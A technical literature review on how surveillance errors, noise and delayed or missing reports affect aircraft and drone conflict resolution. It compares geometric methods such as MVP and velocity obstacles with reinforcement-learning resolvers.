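In the NASA study *Conflict Detection Performance Analysis for Function Allocation Using Time-Shifted Recorded Traffic Data*, Guerreiro, Butler and colleagues distinguish a missed alert, which is a failure to detect a conflict at one attempt, from a missed detection, which is a failure at every attempt. They also count one false alert and one missed alert if the predicted and true conflicts are more than 10 nautical miles or two minutes apart, even when the detector picked the right pair of aircraft. This stricter count makes sense for conflict resolution because a conflict ahead and a conflict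 to the right call for different manoeuvres.

### MVP and velocity obstacles

Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) treats aircraft as particles with the same electric charge, which repel each other. It pushes the ownship away from where the intruder will be at closest approach, just hard enough to reach the separation minimum by then:

$$\Delta\mathbf{v} = -\,\frac{R/\varepsilon - d_{\text{CPA}}}{t_{\text{CPA}}}\;\frac{\mathbf{m}}{d_{\text{CPA}}}.$$

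The factor $\varepsilon$ is close to one when the aircraft are far apart, and falls as they come near, which strengthens the push. (*Uncertainty Quantification* prints the formula without the minus sign. With the paper's own definitions that would steer the ownship towards the intruder, so it is presumably a slip.)

Suppose the predicted miss is 10 metres, the minimum is 50 metres and the closest approach is 15 seconds away. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, MVP adds a sideways velocity of 40/15, or 2.7 metres per second. If an error makes the predicted miss 20 metres instead, MVP adds only 2 metres per second and the aircraft pass 40 metres apart. The 10-metre shortfall equals the error, and MVP can correct it when the next report arrives.

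An error is more harmful when it changes the side on which the intruder appears to pass, because MVP then changes the aircraft's velocity in the opposite direction. If the apparent side changes with every report, each correction cancels the previous one. Two aircraft with different traffic data may even change velocity in the same direction, which leaves their relative velocity unchanged.

The velocity obstacle method finds the set of ownship velocities that would lead to a loss of separation. These velocities fill a cone when drawn as arrows from a common point. The method resolves the conflict with the smallest change in velocity by choosing the point on the cone's edge nearest to the current velocity. In a priority-based version, right-of-way rules decide which aircraft manoeuvres, and the other maintains its velocity.

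### Airliners with ADS-B

Langejan and colleagues ran MVP in BlueSky with 50, 75 and 100 aircraft and three kinds of data: ADS-B that barely meets minimum standards, ADS-B with more realistic performance, and exact states. With minimum-standard ADS-B, 11% of the conflicts detected were false alarms, and the detector missed real conflicts amounting to another 5%. With realistic ADS-B, the figures were 6% and 4%.

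These mistakes had no measurable effect on safety. The number of losses of separation per aircraft did not differ significantly between the three kinds of data, and at the two higher densities it was lowest with ADS-B. With only five repetitions per setting, a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But it makes sense that any effect would be small, because predictions improve as the aircraft approach each other, and a five-minute look-ahead leaves plenty of time to correct an early manoeuvre.

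Aircraft lost separation more often when they had less time to resolve conflicts. A second experiment varied the distance at which aircraft could receive each other's reports. Reducing it from the 96 nautical miles in the minimum standards to 24 raised losses of separation by about 50%, and reducing it to 12 raised them by 250% at the highest density. Two airliners flying head-on at 800 km/h each breach the 5-nautical-mile minimum 79 seconds after they are 24 nautical miles apart, and 29 seconds after they are 12 apart.

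Doubling the range to 192 nautical miles made safety slightly worse. Distance already caused almost no reception failures within the five-minute look-ahead, so the extra power helped little, and it exposed every receiver to interference from more aircraft. In a third experiment, interference alone caused more losses of separation than limited range alone, especially in dense traffic.

### Drones and shallow angles

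For drones the margins are much thinner. Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues, in *Autonomous Separation in U-Space*, tested pairs of drones with a position accuracy of 30 metres, a 50-metre minimum and a 15-second look-ahead. The ownship flew at 20 knots and the intruder at 5, 15, 25 or 35 knots, with every whole-degree difference in heading. They ran each combination 500 times. Their measure of safety is the intrusion prevention rate, the share of conflicts that do not become a loss of separation:

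| Method | Mean rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MVP | 0.985 | 0.009 |
| Velocity obstacle, smallest change | 0.983 | 0.024 |
| Velocity obstacle, priority-based | 0.960 | 0.036 |

MVP failed in 1.5% of conflicts. The failures were mostly mild, with a mean closest distance of 44 metres. The study has no runs with exact positions, so it is unclear how many of these failures are due to position error. The priority-based method probably did worst because only one aircraft manoeuvres, and the other does nothing to correct a bad manoeuvre.

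MVP and the smallest-change method have almost the same average but different spreads. The smallest-change method did much worse at shallow angles, where the aircraft fly in nearly the same direction. With the intruder at 15 knots, its rate was 0.94 for heading differences of 0 to 45 degrees and 1.00 for 90 to 135 degrees. This matters for airspace designs that assign each altitude a range of headings, because the conflicts left at each altitude are then mostly shallow.

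Conflicts at shallow angles are difficult to resolve because the relative speed is low. Two drones on a collision course, both flying at 20 knots with headings 2 degrees apart, have a relative speed of 0.36 metres per second. They are 55 metres apart 15 seconds before they breach the 50-metre zone, and the collision is then still two and a half minutes away. If only one drone manoeuvres and the data are exact, both methods turn the relative velocity just enough to clear the zone. The smallest-change method leaves a relative speed of 0.15 metres per second, and MVP leaves 0.83.

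At a relative speed of 0.15 metres per second, the drones' true relative position changes by 15 centimetres between reports a second apart, while their reported positions jump by metres. The next report can easily put the intruder on the other side and reverse the manoeuvre. MVP moves the drones out of this ambiguous position sooner. But larger speed changes alone do not solve the problem. The velocity obstacle method prevented fewer losses of separation when Rahman and colleagues scaled up the speed by 10%, and fewer still at 15%.

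*Uncertainty Quantification* looked at the same problem one manoeuvre at a time. For two drones at 20 knots and 2 degrees apart, the table gives the share of cases in which the predicted miss distance was still below 50 metres one second after the manoeuvre.

| Error in | Miss before manoeuvre | Velocity obstacle | MVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 m | 99.0% | 48.4% |
| Position | 45 m | 100% | 47.4% |
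| Velocity | 0 m | 74.1% | 9.5% |
| Velocity | 45 m | 96.9% | 22.9% |

At 30 degrees, both methods cleared 50 metres every time. With position errors, MVP succeeded about half the time, which is unsurprising because it aims at the edge of the zone and errors on one side leave it short.

MVP recovers over the following seconds. In the paper's full simulations, each repeated 50,000 times, drones had an 80% chance of receiving a position update each second. On a collision course at 2 degrees with position errors, MVP kept the drones more than 50 metres apart in over 98% of runs, while the velocity obstacle method failed to keep that distance in about 96%. With velocity errors, the velocity obstacle method failed in about 70% of runs.

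The paper conjectures that the most robust method is the one that maximises the distance at closest approach, and it calls for tests of this on other algorithms. Its simulations involve two drones at a time, with independent, normally distributed errors. The 2026 journal version describes the chosen accuracy as typical of rural areas rather than cities.

### Update interval and look-ahead time

Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) varied communication as well as accuracy in *Effect of CNS Systems Performance on Autonomous Separation in U-Space* (CNS stands for communication, navigation and surveillance). They simulated thousands of conflicts between drones that used MVP, with position accuracies of 3, 10 and 30 metres. Reports arrived every 0.05 seconds, every second, or with a delay, in which case 67.5% arrived within 3 seconds and 97.5% within 5.

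With reports every 0.05 seconds, MVP prevented nearly all losses of separation unless the look-ahead was only 6 seconds. It did worse with one report a second, and worse still when reports were delayed. Two drones flying head-on at 35 knots close 36 metres in a second, so even at the normal interval of one second, they cover most of the 50-metre minimum separation between reports.

A longer look-ahead made up for much of this. Increasing it from 6 to 15 seconds improved results considerably, while 50 and 100 seconds added little. With 15 seconds or more, the median prevention rate stayed above 90% even at the lowest accuracy. A 3-second gap takes up half of a 6-second look-ahead but only a fifth of a 15-second one.

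The separation minimum also affected how severe the failures were. MVP prevented a smaller share of breaches with a 50-metre minimum than with a 30-metre one, because 50 metres is harder to maintain. But the worst failure with the 50-metre minimum still left the drones about 25 metres apart, while the worst with the 30-metre minimum was a collision. Comparing only prevention rates can therefore make the 30-metre minimum look safer when it is more dangerous.

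### Why a network needs its own tests

Surveillance errors distort the predicted miss distance by the same amount whether a formula or a network uses the data, but the two can respond to the distortion very differently. With MVP, an error $e$ in the predicted miss changes the commanded velocity by about $e/t_{\text{CPA}}$, and the formula shows that a tiny error can reverse the command when the predicted miss is close to zero. The journal version of *Uncertainty Quantification* gives this ability to trace the effect of an error as a reason to study geometric methods. It contrasts them with ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems whose large-scale optimisation offers no such insight into how robust the resulting rules are.

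A trained network is also a formula, but a very large one. The resolver of Brittain, Yang and Wei has more than 65,000 weights between its two layers of 256 units alone. One can calculate how sensitive its output is to a small change in a given observation, but that sensitivity may be quite different for the next observation.

Training controls the network's behaviour only in the kinds of situation that occur in training. In the en route resolver described earlier, every aircraft flies a fixed route, so exact data place every aircraft on one of a few lines. A position error of 100 metres can make an intruder appear beside its route, which never happened in training. The network will still choose an action, but training has not tested whether that action is sensible. MVP uses the same calculation whether the intruder appears on or off its route.

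When a neural resolver chooses among a few fixed actions, input errors can also change its output abruptly. If the network gives "hold speed" a probability of 0.40 and "slow down" 0.39, and the resolver takes the more probable action, an error of a few metres may change which action it takes. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.03, an error of several hundred metres may have no effect. A network could therefore be more or less tolerant of bad data than MVP, and researchers have to test both with the same errors, separation minimum and look-ahead time to find out which.

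## Position noise and training with noise

Random position noise is the simplest surveillance error to study. Each report puts an aircraft slightly off its true position, and the size and direction of the error change from one report to the next. Researchers can train a network on exact positions (clean training) and add noise only when they test it, so that it receives data unlike any in its training. They can also add noise throughout training (noise training), so that the network learns to control traffic it cannot locate exactly.

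### From a wrong position to a different action

*Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (Badea, Groot and colleagues, 2022) describes an en route resolver with few enough inputs that an error can be traced through it. For each of the two nearest aircraft, the network receives the current distance, the expected distance four time steps later, the distances along two axes and the difference in heading. Four more inputs give the ownship's speed, its preferred speed and the direction of its destination. Every 5 seconds, the network outputs a heading change of up to 22.5 degrees and a speed change of up to 33 knots.

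Suppose an intruder is 10 nautical miles away and its reported position is off by 300 metres. If the error lies along the line between the two aircraft, the apparent distance changes by 300 metres, or 1.6%. If it lies at right angles to that line, the apparent distance changes by less than 3 metres, but the intruder's apparent direction shifts by 0.9 degrees. Drones are much closer together, so a sideways error changes the apparent direction more. An error of 20 metres shifts the apparent direction of a drone 100 metres away by 11 degrees.

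For a small error $\delta o$ in the observation, the change in the action is roughly

$$\delta a \approx J\,\delta o, \qquad J = \frac{\partial a}{\partial o},$$

where $J$ holds the slopes of the network's output with respect to each input. An error therefore does most harm where the slopes are steep. Badea and colleagues plotted their network's average speed command against the relative position of nearby aircraft. At very short distances, strong acceleration appeared right next to strong deceleration, and they could not explain the deceleration. In that region, a small position error could make an aircraft brake when it should speed up.

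A position error can also change which aircraft the network receives data about. If the second and third nearest aircraft are 10.0 and 10.1 nautical miles away, the difference is only 185 metres, and software that ranks aircraft by their reported positions may swap them. The swap changes five inputs at once.

### What noise training changes

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected sum of later rewards after action $a$ in the true state $s$. Clean training looks for the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. With noise, many true states could lie behind one observation $o$. The simulator still computes the reward from the true positions, so noise training looks for the action that does best on average:

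$$a^*(o) = \arg\max_a \int Q(s,a)\,p(s\mid o)\,ds.$$

The weight $p(s\mid o)$ is the probability that the true state is $s$ given the observation $o$. It depends on the size of the errors and on how often each state occurs in the training traffic. For example, if all the training traffic flies on fixed routes, a network trained with noise can learn that an intruder reported 100 metres to the side of a route is almost certainly on it.

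This averaging tends to widen margins, because passing too close costs far more than passing too far apart. Suppose a resolver can choose the miss distance $m$ it aims for. Each metre of miss distance costs $c$, and a loss of separation costs $K$. With exact data, the best aim is the separation minimum $R$. If the actual miss distance varies around $m$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected cost is

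$$cm + K\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$m = R + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{K}{c\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}.$$

If the minimum separation is 50 metres, the error is 10 metres, and a loss of separation is penalised as heavily as 1,000 metres of extra miss distance, the best aim is 77 metres, with a 0.3% chance of a loss of separation. A resolver that still aimed for exactly 50 metres would lose separation half the time. With an error of 20 metres, the best aim rises to 99 metres. The extra margin depends on the penalty. If a loss of separation were penalised only as heavily as 20 metres of miss distance, an error of 10 metres would make the logarithm in the formula for the best aim negative, and the policy with the lowest total penalty would be not to manoeuvre at all.

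Wider margins have a price. Badea and colleagues warn that a more defensive resolver makes larger detours, which take more time and fuel.

Noise also makes learning harder, since the same action after the same observation can lead to different rewards. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this on simulated walking robots trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm Badea and colleagues used. On two difficult tasks, making a four-legged robot run and making a humanoid walk, mild observation noise during training strongly reduced performance after a million steps. The paper presents this as confirming an earlier finding by Glossop and colleagues that noise during training does far more harm than the same noise during testing alone. A resolver trained with noise could therefore do worse than one trained without it because it has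 learned less, even if the best possible noise-trained policy would be safer.

The way researchers add noise also matters. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) trains a network to fly a four-rotor drone and adds separate Gaussian noise to 13 of its 17 inputs, all except the four that hold the previous action. That is reasonable for a drone's own sensors, but in a conflict resolver several inputs come from the same reported position. Adding separate noise to each could produce an intruder whose distance doesn't match its coordinates. A network could then combine these inputs to average out some of the noise, which it couldn't do with real reports. It is more realistic to add noise to the position once and recalculate every input that depends on it.

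### The four tests

*Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (2023) divides the problem into how robust a learned policy is to begin with, and how much special techniques in training and evaluation can improve it. To answer both for noise training, researchers need two networks that differ only in their training data, and they need to test each on exact and on noisy positions. With $N$ as the average number of losses of separation per episode, the four results are:

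| | Tested on exact positions | Tested on noisy positions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | $N_{\text{clean, exact}}$ | $N_{\text{clean, noisy}}$ |
| Noise training | $N_{\text{noise, exact}}$ | $N_{\text{noise, noisy}}$ |

The harm that noise does to a network trained without it is $N_{\text{clean, noisy}} - N_{\text{clean, exact}}$. The benefit of noise training is $N_{\text{clean, noisy}} - N_{\text{noise, noisy}}$, and the harm it does when the data are exact is $N_{\text{noise, exact}} - N_{\text{clean, exact}}$. The comparison should also include flight time, because a network can improve safety by sending aircraft on long detours. A comparison with MVP requires MVP's results on both exact and noisy data.

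The tests must also include enough episodes. If losses of separation are independent events, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 losses per episode, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,200 episodes for each network. Training involves chance too, so each kind of training should be repeated to produce several networks.

Some studies add noise only in testing. *Learning-Based UAV Path Planning for Data Collection with Integrated Collision Avoidance* (2023) tested a learned policy in traffic of 20 drones, with random errors added to the positions of the other drones. The collision rate rose from 0.6% without noise to 0.8% with errors of up to 1 unit (presumably a metre) along each axis, 1.1% with errors of up to 3, and 1.3% with errors of up to 5. With noise of up to 5 in both position and velocity, the rate was at most 1.6%. The paper describes this as a high tolerance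 to noise, although the rate more than doubled. The study did not include a network trained with noise, so its results don't show how much of the increase such training could have prevented.

*Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (2020), a study of controlling a moving fluid, trained policies at several noise levels and tested each across a range of levels. Surprisingly, the policy trained without noise was slightly more robust overall than the others.

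### Two networks against MVP

The closest work to this experiment in drone conflict resolution is a 2025 paper that Vlaskin and colleagues presented at SESAR Innovation Days, a European conference on air traffic research. They trained two networks to give speed and heading commands based on the states of the ownship and other drones. They trained one with exact positions and the other with Gaussian noise added to the observed positions. They used MVP as the benchmark.

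Training with noise only slightly changed the number of losses of separation. Both networks consistently had fewer losses than MVP, so Vlaskin and colleagues conclude that the learned resolver is more robust to noise.

A lower count of losses of separation with noisy data is good evidence that a resolver is safer in those conditions, but weaker evidence that it tolerates noise better. Suppose MVP had 10 losses with exact data and 15 with noise, while a network had 5 and 10. The network would be safer in both cases, but noise would have added five losses for each resolver.

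Other studies show that the ranking can change even without noise. In their 2026 study of drones merging for landing, Vlaskin and colleagues found MVP safer than a learned central manager, which did badly in a few outlying scenarios. The manager was at a disadvantage because it gave commands every 50 seconds, while MVP gave them every 10. In *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra also found more losses of separation with a learned resolver than with MVP, although the learned resolver acted earlier against aircraft that were not yet in conflict.

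The two networks in the 2025 study may have succeeded because both preferred to change speed and stay on course. MVP can reverse the direction of its push when noise shifts an intruder's apparent position from one side to the other. A drone that only slows down avoids this error because it does not have to choose a side. But speed changes cannot resolve a head-on conflict, because the drones stay on the same line. The networks' advantage over MVP may therefore depend on the mix of angles at which the drones meet.

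The small effect of noise training may also be specific to position noise. In *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution*, Fremond, Xu and colleagues found that networks trained with several kinds of disturbance were much safer than one trained in ideal conditions.

### Offsets of up to 500 metres

Badea and colleagues had trained resolvers with position errors three years earlier, for airliners with a separation minimum of 5 nautical miles. Ten aircraft flew at 400 to 500 knots between random points, and each loss of separation cost 10 points in a reward that all the aircraft shared. (The paper gives the airspace an area of 125 to 250 square nautical miles. The flights take about 20 minutes, long enough to cover 150 nautical miles, so these figures are more likely the lengths of its sides.)

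At every time step, each surrounding aircraft's reported position had a 50% or 100% chance of a random offset of up to 500 metres. These networks also trained with a steady wind of up to 30 metres per second, in a random direction for each episode. Two further networks trained instead with action delays, in which the aircraft continued as before for up to 3 seconds after a command. Badea and colleagues give averages over 100 episodes.

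| Conditions in training and testing | Losses of separation per episode | Time steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, wind or delays | 0.52 | 248.07 |
| Position offsets at 50% of steps, with wind | 0.48 | 248.85 |
| Position offsets at 100% of steps, with wind | 0.79 | 250.76 |
| Action delays at 50% of steps | 0.78 | 248.39 |
| Action delays at 100% of steps | 0.83 | 243.86 |

Each row of the table describes a different network, tested in the same conditions it was trained in. The table has no results for a network trained without noise and tested with it, so it cannot show whether training with noise helped. It also does not separate the effect of position error from that of wind. A uniform wind carries all aircraft equally, but it pushes them off the direct line to their destinations and changes their ground speeds.

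The drop from 0.52 to 0.48 surprised Badea and colleagues, who offer three possible explanations. Errors at half the steps may be too few to matter. The network may act early because other aircraft sometimes appear closer than they are. Or the errors may help in head-on conflicts by making each aircraft appear slightly to one side, which makes it easier to choose which way to turn.

The head-on explanation is doubtful. Badea and colleagues found that their clean-trained network had a strong bias towards left turns in imminent conflicts. Two aircraft that meet head-on and both turn left move apart, so the network already had a workable convention. If errors make one aircraft turn left and the other right, both move towards the same side and the conflict remains. Early action is a more plausible explanation. An offset makes an intruder seem too far away about as often as too close, but a network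 that responds to the first sign of danger will respond sooner when the apparent distances fluctuate.

The drop could be due to chance, however. If losses of separation are independent, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.10, more than twice the drop of 0.04. The rise from 0.52 to 0.79 is 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real, though random variation in training can also make two networks differ.

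The delays did about as much harm as constant position offsets. At 450 knots, an aircraft travels up to 700 metres during a 3-second delay, so the two disturbances are similar in size. Delays at every step also shortened the episodes by about four time steps. Badea and colleagues explain that the aircraft stayed longer on their default course towards the destination before turning away, so they arrived sooner but less safely.

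Extra traffic has a much larger effect than any of these. When Badea and colleagues tested the clean-trained network with 20 aircraft instead of 10, losses of separation rose from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode.

### Giving the network the size of the error

Instead of learning a margin from noisy examples, a resolver can have one built into its conflict detector. Sui, Zhou and Cui (2024), in *Priority-based intelligent resolution method of multi-aircraft flight conflicts*, took this approach with a network trained by ACKTR, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They treat an aircraft's future position as a normal distribution around the predicted one. The standard deviation across the track is constant, because the flight management system controls it, while the one along the track grows with the prediction time $t$:

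$$\sigma_{\text{AT}} = \sigma_{\text{AT}_0} + \alpha t.$$

For each aircraft, the detector draws an ellipse that contains the true position with a chosen probability, then a circle around the ellipse. It reports a conflict if the circles of two aircraft come within 10 kilometres of each other horizontally while the aircraft are within 300 metres vertically. The navigation standard that Sui and colleagues assume limits each circle's radius to 1 nautical mile, so the two circles can increase the required distance between aircraft by up to 3.7 kilometres.

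The network receives the size of each aircraft's ellipse along with its predicted position, speed, heading and type, for up to 30 aircraft at five times over the next 12 minutes. In principle, it can leave more room around an aircraft whose position is less certain. The resolvers described so far don't receive the ellipse sizes, so they have to learn one margin for all the errors in their input.

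With 20 to 30 aircraft in the airspace, the method resolved 94% of the multi-aircraft conflicts in the training set and 85% of 1,000 new ones. Sui and colleagues did not test it without the position error, so it is unknown how much the wider circles helped. The network also mostly chose altitude changes, which work regardless of errors in horizontal position. In their description, the error only enlarges the circles, and the network doesn't receive randomly displaced positions, as it would in noise training.

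In papers on conflict resolution, "uncertainty" often refers to something other than position noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Path Stretch Vector Resolution in Dense Traffic* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2022) deals with uncertainty in manoeuvres, where an aircraft may not carry out a command exactly even if the network has perfect traffic data. Badea and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that learned resolvers can handle uncertain positions of other aircraft.

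### Why noise training might add little

One possible reason is that the errors are too small to matter. This fits the airliner study, where the average offset of 250 metres is 2.7% of the separation minimum. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close 2.3 kilometres between decisions, about nine times the average offset. The explanation is weaker for drones. Rahman and colleagues tested MVP with a position accuracy of 30 metres and a separation minimum of 50 metres. If the 2025 drone networks faced similar conditions, their errors were far from negligible.

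Errors that persist may do more harm than errors that change independently at each step. Suppose noise puts an airliner's heading 3 degrees off course, to the left or right at random, at each 5-second step. Each step then moves the aircraft about 60 metres sideways. Over two minutes these deviations partly cancel and typically add up to 300 metres, whereas a constant 3-degree error would add up to 1,450 metres. A robotics study, *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023), compared the two kinds of error in a network that pushed objects to a target. Errors that stayed the same for a whole episode reduced its success more than errors redrawn at every step. The network did better with a little step-by-step noise than with none, possibly because more varied observations triggered useful behaviour.

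Frequent decisions help in the same way, because each new report is a chance to correct the last manoeuvre. As with repeated conflict detection, they help less when the same error lasts for many reports.

Training without noise may also prepare a network for noise to some extent. SAC rewards a network for keeping its actions partly random while it learns, so aircraft often stray from the intended path even when their reported positions are exact, and the network has to recover. The reward function can have a similar effect by encouraging a wider margin between aircraft. In the en route resolver of Guo and colleagues, the proximity penalty is meant to start at 10 nautical miles, far outside the 3-mile minimum.

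Further tests could distinguish between these explanations. If small errors are the reason, noise training should become more useful as the errors grow relative to the separation minimum. If frequent decisions are the reason, it should become more useful when the network acts less often.

Persistent errors are also a problem for training with noise. When the errors in training are independent, the next report will probably correct the last one, so a network can learn to keep a fairly narrow margin. That margin may be too narrow when an error lasts for the whole encounter, even if the error is no larger than those in training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found more generally that robustness to one tested change did not ensure robustness to another, even when both affected the same part of the system.

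## Late and missing reports

When a report is late or missing, the resolver has to work from an old position and has no information about what the aircraft has done since.

### How far an aircraft moves between reports

An intruder flying at speed $v$ covers a distance $v\tau$ in the $\tau$ seconds after a report. At 250 metres per second, an airliner moves 3 kilometres between radar updates 12 seconds apart, about a third of the 5-nautical-mile separation minimum. Extrapolating along the reported velocity removes the resulting position error as long as the aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

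If the intruder turns at a rate $\omega$ (in radians per second), it ends up to the side of its extrapolated position by

$$e = \frac{v}{\omega}\,(1-\cos\omega\tau) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,\omega\,\tau^2.$$

An airliner turning at 1.5 degrees a second changes its heading by 18 degrees in 12 seconds and ends about 470 metres to the side of its original straight path. The error in a straight-line prediction grows roughly with the square of the report's age, so one missed report, which doubles that age, nearly quadruples the error.

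For drones, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) uses a cruising speed of 20 metres per second, one-second time steps and a 100-metre minimum. The table assumes a turn rate of 15 degrees a second, because drones can turn much faster than airliners.

| Intruder | Age of report | Distance flown since | Sideways error after extrapolation |
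|---|---|---|---|
| Turning airliner | 12 s | 3,000 m | 470 m |
| Turning airliner | 24 s | 6,000 m | 1,820 m |
| Turning drone | 1 s | 20 m | 2.6 m |
| Turning drone | 5 s | 100 m | 57 m |

With a report every second, extrapolation makes the drone's position error almost negligible. After five seconds without a report, the error is more than half the separation minimum. Changes of speed also cause error. The drones in Zongo and Wei's simulation follow fixed routes and can change speed by 2.57 metres per second at each step. A drone that speeds up by that amount five times in a row ends 39 metres ahead of its extrapolated position.

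Extrapolation also magnifies position noise. If two successive radar positions have independent errors of 100 metres, extending the line through them by one more interval gives an error of $\sqrt{5}\times 100$, or 224 metres, which is still far less than 3 kilometres.

The effect of old position reports on the calculated separation depends on where the resolver runs. A resolver on the ground still calculates the right distance between two drones flying in line at the same speed, provided their positions are equally old. An onboard resolver compares its own drone's current position with an old one for the intruder. If both drones fly at 20 metres per second and uncorrected reports are one second old, a drone 100 metres ahead appears to be 80 metres away, and a drone 100 metres behind appears to be 120 metres away. The error is more dangerous for the leading drone because it makes the separation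 look larger than it is.

### Why the latest observation is not enough

Reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) points out that a delay breaks this assumption.

Suppose a resolver on the ground has a three-second-old report of a drone flying at 20 metres per second. If the resolver has since sent three commands to slow down, the drone is now flying at 12.3 metres per second. If it has sent three commands to speed up, the drone is flying at 27.7 metres per second and is 31 metres farther along its route than in the first case. A network that receives only the old report has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same action probabilities. In the first case, it may well send another slowdown command because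 the report does not reflect the earlier ones.

The standard remedy is to add to the observation every action taken since the last report. With a delay of $\Delta$ steps, the resulting augmented state is

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\, a_{t-\Delta},\, a_{t-\Delta+1},\, \ldots,\, a_{t-1}).$$

*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) traces this technique to Altman and Nain in 1992 and Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht in 2003. The augmented state determines a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible present state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) calculates an action's expected reward by averaging its reward over that belief. Learning can then proceed as if there were no delay, but with a larger state.

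The state grows quickly with the length of the delay. Three possible actions over five steps give 243 sequences, while the 91 headings of NASA's drone resolver give more than six billion. A neural network has to learn how the actions combine, though it doesn't need a separate entry for each sequence. Zongo and Wei's observation and that of the New York air taxi resolver each contain one previous action, which covers a delay of at most one step in the ownship's own data.

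If the delay varies, the network also needs the time since the last report as an input. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) adds the number of steps since the last new observation. Reports can also arrive out of order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), the state from step 3 arrives before the state from step 2, and the agent waits for the older one so that it can use them in sequence. With traffic data, however, a resolver is better off using the newest position at once. The older one is then useful mainly for estimating speed and turn rate.

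A delay in carrying out commands has much the same effect as a delay in observation. In both cases the resolver chooses an action for time $t$ using observations that stop at $t-\Delta$. According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the two delays add together, so positions 2 seconds old and manoeuvres that start 3 seconds late amount to a 5-second delay. Badea and colleagues' results for action delays of up to 3 seconds are therefore a rough guide to the harm late reports might do.

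The remedy is less complete in traffic, because the ownship knows its own recent actions but not those of the intruders. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent's last observation and its own later actions are sufficient if each agent fully observes its own state and its movement depends only on its own state and actions. Aircraft in flight mostly meet these conditions. But the proof concerns agents that observe only themselves, whereas a conflict resolver has to predict where the intruders are now, which depends on commands it has not received. If every aircraft uses the same network, the ownship could try to reconstruct an intruder's commands by running the network for that intruder, but it would need the intruder's observation, which may differ from its own.

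Researchers disagree about whether observation and action delays are equivalent when there are several agents. In *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that they cannot be, because every agent has its own action delay and affects the shared state. Sintes and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent, even when delays differ between agents, provided that each agent has a fixed delay and uses its full history of observations and actions. Their proof doesn't cover observations in which every intruder's report has a different and changing age, which is usually the case with ADS-B and is what Fu and colleagues study.

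### Networks with memory

Instead of receiving a list of past actions, a network can carry information forward from one decision to the next. A recurrent network does this with a hidden state, a vector that it updates with each new observation:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, o_t).$$

The action then depends on $h_t$ instead of on $o_t$ alone. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, learns how much of the old vector to keep at each update. A transformer instead receives the last several observations together and uses attention to weight them. Either network can learn to estimate a turn from successive headings, or to keep allowing for an aircraft that disappeared from the data two seconds ago.

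A conflict resolver with a recurrent network does not necessarily retain information from earlier reports. *Adaptive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution* (Fremond, Xu and Inalhan, 2024) uses a recurrent network to handle any number of intruders. A network that reads through a list of intruders in this way may start afresh at the next decision, keeping nothing from previous reports.

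Fu and colleagues train an extra network, the compensator, to reconstruct the present observation from past observations, past actions and the delay for each observed agent. One version produces the reconstruction in a single pass. Another works step by step, taking more steps for agents with older data. The stepwise version works better with long or unfamiliar delays, but in one test it took about 0.02 seconds per reconstruction, compared with 0.004 seconds for the single-pass version. Either would fit easily into a one-second decision cycle, although computing time would also depend on the aircraft's hardware.

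They tested the method on simple pursuit and navigation games and on battles in the video game StarCraft. Without compensation, networks trained with delayed data did badly in all six tasks and almost never won the two hardest battles. In several tasks, networks using the full method performed as well as those trained without delay. Networks trained with delays but no compensator also did poorly when the delay in testing was shorter than any in training. A resolver trained on reports that are always three seconds old could make the same mistake with fresh ones, by allowing for movement that has not happened.

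A compensator can also work with a network that is already trained. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) gives a pre-trained policy an estimate of the present state instead of the raw observation.

### What to put in place of a missing report

When an expected report doesn't arrive, the software around the network still has to build an observation, and how it does so can matter as much as the loss itself.

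The simplest way to handle a missing report is to fill the intruder's entry with zeros. If positions are relative to the ownship, zeros put the intruder at the ownship's position, and the network may react as if to a collision. If positions are absolute and scaled to between 0 and 1, as in the resolver of Guo and colleagues, zeros represent a stationary aircraft at one corner of the scaled area. Zeros mean "no aircraft" only if they were used that way in training, for instance to fill unused places in a fixed-length list. The network then can't distinguish a lost intruder from an empty place.

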